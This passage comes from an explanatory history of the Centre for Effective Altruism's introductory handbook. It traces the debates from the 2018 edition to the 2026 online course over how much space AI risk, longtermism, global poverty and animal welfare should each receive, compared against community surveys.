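| Far future | Open Philanthropy (21), Future of Humanity Institute (17), MIRI (17), CEA (15), Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (11), Center for Applied Rationality (11), Centre for the Future of Intelligence (10), 80,000 Hours (7), Future of Life Institute (6), Foundational Research Institute (5), Raising for Effective Giving (4) | 124 | 66% |
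| Global poverty | GiveWell (20), Rethink Charity (11), The Life You Can Save (11) | 42 | 22% |
| Animals | Animal Charity Evaluators (17), Sentience Institute (3), Wild-Animal Suffering Research (3) | 23 | 12% |

The commenter believed that most of the people in the first row worked on AI, and concluded that giving AI 45 percent of the space "wouldn't be wildly off-kilter" if the handbook were meant to reflect where full-time attention went. AI's share of the staff would have matched its share of the handbook if about 70 percent of the far-future staff worked on it.

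Critics objected mainly to the choice of organisations. They argued that someone who joins a development charity or a government aid department to do the most good is working full-time on effective altruism, but that Oxfam has no reason to send updates to the movement's newsletter. One critic wrote that leaving such people out on the grounds that they aren't really effective altruists would beg the question. Another named missing animal organisations, including Sentience Politics, which had appeared in the newsletter, and the Good Food Institute, which described itself as applying the principles of effective altruism to the food system. The list also left out people who earned to give. The commenter answered that it was a quick sample with a large margin of error, but not one large enough to change the result.

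The result is quite sensitive to who is on the list. Adding 60 people at poverty and animal organisations would bring the far future's share below half. The result also depends on how organisations are sorted. CEA, 80,000 Hours and the Center for Applied Rationality count as far-future organisations, although much of their work consisted of running conferences, advising on careers and teaching people to reason better. The survey put such work in separate categories. Without those three organisations, the far future's share falls from 66 to 58 percent. The headcount is good evidence that the far future had become the main concern of organisations at the centre of the movement, but it provides little evidence about everyone else whose job was trying to do the most good.

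Forum users seem to have found merit on both sides. The original criticism scored 20 votes, the headcount 22, and the objection about development workers 19.

The dispute involved two questions that people often confused. One was which causes matter most. The commenter who gave the headcount said the most involved people favoured the far future and AI because they had "better access to the balance of reason". People who work on a problem all day may well understand it better than those who answer a survey once a year. But organisations also hire people who share their priorities and grow when donors share them, so their staff numbers partly reflect earlier decisions by founders and funders. To decide whether AI deserves more effort than malaria, a reader needs the arguments about both causes, which neither the survey nor the headcount provides.

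Commenters also disagreed about whether a book called *The Effective Altruism Handbook* should report the movement's views or its publisher's. One praised the book as "representative of current EA priorities". Another replied that CEA was passing off its opinion of what the priorities should be as a description of what they were. This objection didn't depend on whether CEA was right about AI. The original critic accepted that CEA was entitled to strong opinions and would have been happier with a title like "CEA's Guide to Effective Altruism".

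A book that tries to represent the movement has to settle who belongs to it. The critic admitted being unsure about this and leaning towards the survey because they preferred its result. The survey and the headcount can both be accurate, since a movement's employees often have different priorities from its members. An editor could have reported both in a paragraph, which would have told newcomers more than any allocation of pages.

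### Dalton's reply

Dalton said the selection reflected CEA's best guess that people should concentrate on a variety of ways to improve the long-term future. Dalton also said that AI risk was more unusual than global health or animal welfare and easier to misunderstand, so readers needed several articles for background.

The second reason has some force, because it takes longer to explain how a computer program might kill everyone than why a child needs a mosquito net. That justifies a longer treatment of AI, but it doesn't explain why the poverty article spent so much of its shorter space on reasons to do something else. The first reason doesn't fully account for the emphasis on AI either, because a handbook covering a variety of ways to improve the future could have included much more on preventing pandemics or nuclear war. Dalton later said he hoped to reduce the impression that AI "follows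 obviously from a long-term future focus".

Dalton apologised for how the animal and poverty articles had come across. CEA had commissioned them together with the profile of the long-term future, and all three had the same outline: the case for the cause, common concerns about it, and reasons a reader might not support it. He had meant to show how many assumptions lie behind any choice of cause. The articles on AI, biosecurity and government came later and were mostly conference talks without that outline. So the long-term future in general received the same scrutiny as poverty and animals, but AI, which had more pages than any other cause, did not. That looks like an accident of how CEA assembled the book, since Dalton said the contents had grown out of a series on CEA's website and that he should have reconsidered them when the series became an e-book.

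Dalton pointed out that the 2015 book had also been CEA's selection under the same name, so keeping the title was not much of a change. That is true, but a title that suggests a whole movement's views does less harm when the contents are balanced. He promised to identify the book as CEA's on the title page and in the introduction, and to say there that others would have chosen different essays.

A commenter named Evan wanted CEA to go further and negotiate the contents with other organisations, including charity evaluators such as GiveWell. He suggested using nearly the same handbook in every language, so that CEA's English version would not present the movement differently from another organisation's German one. On 7 May, Dalton told him that failing to consult more widely beforehand "was clearly a mistake", and agreed to ask others what to include. But he doubted that democracy suited editorial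 decisions, and said the "electorate" was hard to define. If a compromise was impossible, he would publish a guide under CEA's name that incorporated most of the criticism. He also held off making the new edition the Forum's recommended introduction until more people wanted that.

### The revision that didn't come

CEA changed the contents on 23 May 2018, three weeks after the release. Dalton said he had by then finished the minor corrections and planned to add four pieces. Two were 80,000 Hours' framework for comparing problems and its forthcoming article on how people in the movement can divide work among themselves. The other two would have strengthened coverage of the neglected causes: the Sentience Institute's summaries of the main questions in animal advocacy, and David Roodman's research for GiveWell on whether deworming children helps them. Dalton expected the larger changes to take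 perhaps a couple of months.

He later added that CEA had made the third edition a lower priority because of a leadership change and the launch of a new version of the Forum, and could not commit to a date. Dalton became CEA's interim executive director in January 2019.

*EA Still Needs an Updated and Representative Introductory Guidebook* revived the subject later in 2019. Many people had gone back to recommending MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, but that book was four years old, had little on AI and seemed to underestimate how much the climate might warm. Chen did not object to the handbook's emphasis on the far future, but he would still have recommended MacAskill's book first because it was better written. He found the handbook's lightly edited talks long-winded, and a fairer division of pages would not have fixed that.

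Some readers proposed that CEA help MacAskill update his book, as the charity The Life You Can Save was then doing with Singer's book of the same name. Another reader thought any printed book would soon be out of date again and preferred a collection whose parts could be updated separately. Dalton's successor as content specialist replied that CEA knew the handbook was not ideal and had consulted people with expertise in different causes, but had not yet released any edits and was unsure when it would.

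CEA eventually accepted the main complaint. On its web page *Mistakes we've made*, last updated in January 2024, CEA says it was a mistake to present the second edition as the thinking of the whole movement when the book reflected the opinions of certain staff members. It says it should have either changed the contents or made clear whose views they were. CEA could concede this and still believe that AI deserved the space.

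The handbook is one of several examples on the page. CEA failed to provide strong talks on animal advocacy at its 2015 and 2016 conferences, partly because none of the organisers worked in that field. From late 2017 until early 2021, the reading list on the homepage of EffectiveAltruism.org covered several longtermist causes but left out global poverty, which was then the most popular cause in the movement's survey. By CEA's account, the same imbalance therefore remained on its website for more than two years after Dalton's apology.

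## The online handbook that replaced the books

CEA's next handbook was a set of web pages that staff could keep changing. By October 2019 Aaron Gertler, who had succeeded Dalton as content specialist, was asking Forum users what to put in it. In *EA Handbook 3.0*, he wrote that he would probably use excerpts from a wide range of articles, publishing them as Forum posts before compiling them into one document. He hoped this would make the handbook easier to update. The readers he had in mind ranged from an aid worker preparing for one of the movement's conferences to a student who had just come across a university group.

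Gertler released the first part, "Motivation", on 28 May 2020. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Handbook, Third Edition*, he described the handbook as "a living document". A reader found it odd that he had left out Alexander's "Efficient Charity", which both earlier editions had included, and Gertler hoped to add it later. The same reader recommended a strongly atheist essay by Yudkowsky. Gertler preferred to avoid it because the handbook carried the Centre's name, and he thought some readers would conclude that effective altruists ought to be atheists, however many disclaimers he added. Critics of the 2018 edition had worried that readers would draw a similar mistaken conclusion about AI.

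### From a book to a course

The complete third edition had eight parts, which CEA called sequences, and was probably online by 2021. The Forum's topic page *Introduction to effective altruism* dates the handbook's main post to 5 March 2020, but even the first part came out later than that. The handbook's link to the Vox article *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* dates from 10 November 2020. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists the handbook under 2021.

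By then the plan had changed. Groups at Oxford, Berkeley and other universities had been teaching newcomers in weekly seminars. CEA had adapted their courses into an introductory program, and it asked Gertler to turn that curriculum into the handbook. Each part had essential readings, further readings and exercises. In *Part 1*, CEA offered readers a free copy of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* and let them read its opening chapters in place of most of the assigned articles. This was sensible, since many people had preferred MacAskill's book to the 2018 handbook.

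The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began running the online course every month in mid-2021. One participant, commenting on *There will now be EA Virtual Programs every month* (2021), said the course had attracted enough people to make a new university group possible. The course is free and lasts eight weeks. According to *Learn the core ideas of Effective Altruism*, a 2025 page advertising it, groups of four to eight people meet with a facilitator for an hour and a half each week. By 2026, CEA's *Intro to effective altruism* advertised a community of more than 3,000 learners from over 50 countries.

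People taking the course can discuss their doubts about an article with others the same week, whereas readers of the 2018 e-book had to look elsewhere for answers. The choice of readings still matters a great deal, because everyone in the group has read the same articles and the facilitator is there partly to explain effective altruism.

### Was the third edition balanced?

After leaving CEA, Gertler defended the third edition against a Forum user who thought it still leaned towards longtermism. He counted three parts, on the effectiveness mindset, differences in impact and compassion, as having a near-term focus. Another three covered longtermism, existential risk and emerging technologies (AI and engineered pandemics). The seventh covered criticisms. The last, on careers, leaned towards longtermism because it relied on material from 80,000 Hours.

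The critic agreed that the third edition was better than the second, but called that "a very low bar to clear". The critic thought the three early parts were mostly about general ideas such as triage and empathy, while the essential readings in the three later parts argued directly for longtermist causes. More articles on poverty and animals were among the optional readings, which the critic expected many people to skip.

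Gertler replied that even the general essays used examples from poverty, medicine and animal welfare. In the two groups he had taught, participants spent the first three weeks discussing almost nothing else. Longtermism needed more explanation, and population ethics alone took up most of a week. But he accepted that the handbook needed detailed pieces on work such as malaria prevention, and said he had left CEA with 19 pages of notes on possible changes.

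The critic was right about the readings. A newcomer can read an essay on triage, learn that some choices save more lives than others, and still know nothing about how a malaria charity works. The critic also noticed that the part on criticisms omitted the most common objection to longtermism, that people can hardly influence the far future. Gertler assumed the critic was correct about this, and said he hadn't noticed the gap because both his groups had raised the objection themselves. That reflects well on the course, but someone reading the handbook alone would have had to think of the objection without help.

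Gertler had also asked four people from the global development and animal welfare communities for advice, and two sent useful comments. He wished he had asked more people. About a dozen paid test readers also helped, but each saw only some of the parts, so they couldn't judge the overall balance.

### The fourth edition and CEA's reasons

On 22 August 2022, *Give us feedback on the new version of the Effective Altruism Handbook!* (Dalton, Rothman and CEA Groups Team, 2022) announced a fourth edition that would also be the suggested curriculum for the introductory program. In 2018 Dalton had called the lack of wider consultation on an earlier edition a mistake. This time, he and his colleague Lizka Vaintrob reviewed the old curriculum, collected comments from people who taught it, and then showed a draft to about 15 people, including critics of earlier editions and people from every major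 cause area.

The Centre for Effective Altruism described the content as "(very) roughly" 50 percent core principles, 30 percent longtermism and existential risk, 10 percent animal welfare and 10 percent global health and wellbeing. The principles included making trade-offs, seeking the truth and paying attention to scale. Longtermism and existential risk therefore made up about three-fifths of the material on causes.

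CEA chose this split mainly because AI takes more space to explain well, which was also one of Dalton's reasons in 2018. CEA also wanted to be roughly representative of people who had been involved for a long time. It gave some weight to the movement's founders, its most engaged members and experts in comparing causes, and "not too much weight" to everyone who answered the movement's survey. Based on "rough research", it believed that each of these groups would on average give more than 60 percent of the movement's future resources to longtermist causes.

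CEA recognised that readers might infer from the balance of content what they were supposed to believe. To reduce this risk, it added criticisms of each cause and devoted the seventh chapter to helping readers work through their own doubts. This improved on the 2018 edition, in which AI had received less scrutiny than animals or poverty. But the seventh chapter comes after three chapters on existential risk, longtermism and AI, and readers may have formed a view by then.

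CEA also moved existential risk ahead of longtermism, which had preceded it in the third edition. The present handbook introduces longtermism afterwards, as a view that "can bolster" the case for reducing existential risk. This order is better because someone who gives no special weight to the far future can still see why a pandemic worse than COVID-19 would be terrible.

One reader questioned the principles themselves. As this reader understood it, a new article called "Four Ideas You Already Believe In" argued that effective altruism follows from four beliefs most people hold. The reader replied that accepting all four wouldn't commit anyone to effective altruism, because a person might also believe in special duties to a particular group, or care strongly about one cause, and those beliefs might override the four. The objection is sound, and it shows that the half of the handbook that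 didn't favour a cause also needed defending.

That October, Dalton published a fuller policy, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Moderation and Content*. In it, about a third of introductory content is on principles. Of the material on causes, roughly 50 percent is on existential risk, 20 percent on global development, 15 percent on animals and 15 percent on other causes, including broader longtermism. CEA doesn't explain why the share for principles is so much lower than in August. One possible reason is that many readings teach a principle through a cause, so an editor could count them under either.

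The policy also rejects choosing ideas mainly for their appeal to newcomers, which CEA calls "bait and switch". If most committed members work on AI, a course mainly about malaria nets would mislead people about what they were joining. CEA admits that the people whose judgement it prefers may be biased. Highly engaged members tend to be people who already agreed with the movement's ideas, and experts in comparing causes may be drawn to unusual conclusions. *CEA's Approach to Moderation and Content Curation* (Dalton, 2023) added in June 2023 that CEA's staff often favoured longtermism and that readers should expect some bias.

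### The handbook today

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) asked for suggestions again in August 2023, when it thought thousands of people used the handbook each year. It wasn't planning to fundamentally change the balance of causes. By April 2024, CEA had finished a revision with fewer edits than expected. It added an overview of global health from the website Our World in Data and a newer paper on AI. It also replaced some older criticisms of free spending in the movement with readings on the danger of breaking ordinary moral rules for the sake of good results. These changes followed the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor. Staff found some outdated material hard to replace, because anything they wrote on AI regulation would soon be out of date too.

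Carey has since added a note to his 2015 announcement directing readers to "a 2025 edition". This is probably the same online handbook. An entry dated 2025 in Stafforini's bibliography uses the current handbook's opening text as its abstract. *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), a review of CEA's 2025 work by its chief executive and his chief of staff, mentions a new career course and a redesigned website but no new handbook.

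In May 2026, *The Introduction to Effective Altruism Handbook* had 91 posts in eight chapters, with these reading times.

| Chapter | Minutes | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1. Helping more people, and seeking the truth | 90 | 14% |
| 2. Global poverty and differences in impact | 130 | 20% |
| 3. Animals and impartial concern | 67 | 10% |
| 4. Existential risk, especially pandemics | 49 | 7% |
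| 5. Longtermism and forecasting | 67 | 10% |
| 6. Risks from AI | 96 | 15% |
| 7. Doubts and counterarguments | 105 | 16% |
| 8. Acting on the ideas | 51 | 8% |
| Total | 655 | 100% |

Existential risk, longtermism and AI together take 212 minutes, or 32 percent, close to the 30 percent CEA gave in 2022. The poverty chapter is the longest, but it also teaches readers how to compare interventions and make rough estimates. The chapters on existential risk and longtermism include lessons on expected value and forecasting. Because the figures count whole chapters, they slightly overstate the time spent on causes.

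The June 2026 copy of the AI chapter, *Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)*, starts with the case for concern, listing the Vox article, a 2023 article by Max Roser on when experts expect advanced AI, and the paper "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress". The section on solutions has an overview of AI governance and part of 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem, which readers are asked to skim for practical ways to help. The last assigned reading is a talk on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. A Forum user had recommended the talk when Gertler first asked for suggestions.

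The Forum gives the Vox article a reading time of 43 minutes, almost half that of the whole chapter. The article dates from December 2018, before the public had used anything like today's AI systems, and the s-risk talk is from 2017. The basic argument that a capable system might pursue the wrong goals has aged fairly well. Roser's article is a bigger problem for a reader in 2026 because it discusses forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, which go out of date quickly.

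Writing by people who doubt that AI is an existential threat appears mainly in the optional readings. *More to explore on 'Risks from Artificial Intelligence'* includes "Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case", at 41 minutes, and a shorter personal account of scepticism. A participant who reads only the AI chapter's assigned readings will learn much more about the case for worrying than about the case against.

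### The survey and CEA's policy

*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025), the movement's most recent published survey of causes, gives some idea of how well the handbook's balance matches members' priorities. It analysed about 1,850 responses. AI risk and global health tied as the highest-rated causes. 35 percent of respondents rated AI risk a top priority and 30 percent rated global health one, though each person could give several causes that rating. Animal welfare, which 21 percent rated a top priority, was among the highest-rated causes for the first time.

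Respondents also divided the movement's resources between broad areas. The table compares their average answers with the reading time of the handbook's five chapters on causes, which totals 409 minutes.

| Area | Handbook's cause chapters | All respondents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Longtermism, existential risk and AI | 52% | 35% |
| Helping people in the near term | 32% | 37% |
| Animals | 16% | 24% |

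Part of the gap may come from AI being harder to explain. But CEA's claim about its most engaged members now looks doubtful. In 2022 it thought they would give over 60 percent to longtermist causes, while survey respondents who reported "high or considerable" engagement in 2024 gave 38.9 percent. That group is probably broader than the one CEA had in mind, and opinions may have shifted after FTX. The difference is still large, so CEA should check its estimate before using it to plan another edition.

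Zach Robinson, CEA's chief executive since February 2024, doesn't think CEA should copy the survey. In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, he argued in August 2024 that doing so would give everyone's view equal weight, regardless of how much they had thought about the question. He sees the community as CEA's "team, not its customers". He wrote that effective altruism "is not AI safety", but expected AI safety to receive more of CEA's attention than any other cause. At CEA's 2023 conferences, 64 percent of the main-stage content on particular causes was about existential risk.

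Robinson was also uneasy about relying on experts. CEA could use surveys of attendees at a leaders' meeting to justify more emphasis on existential risk, invite more people who work on it to the next meeting, and then find even stronger support. A commenter raised a similar concern about funders, whose preferences affect whom CEA can hire and which experts those people trust. The commenter wanted CEA to tell newcomers early on if practical reasons such as funding had influenced its choice of causes.

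The Centre for Effective Altruism continued Robinson's approach in its strategy for 2025 and 2026, choosing to keep promoting general principles "rather than becoming an AI org".
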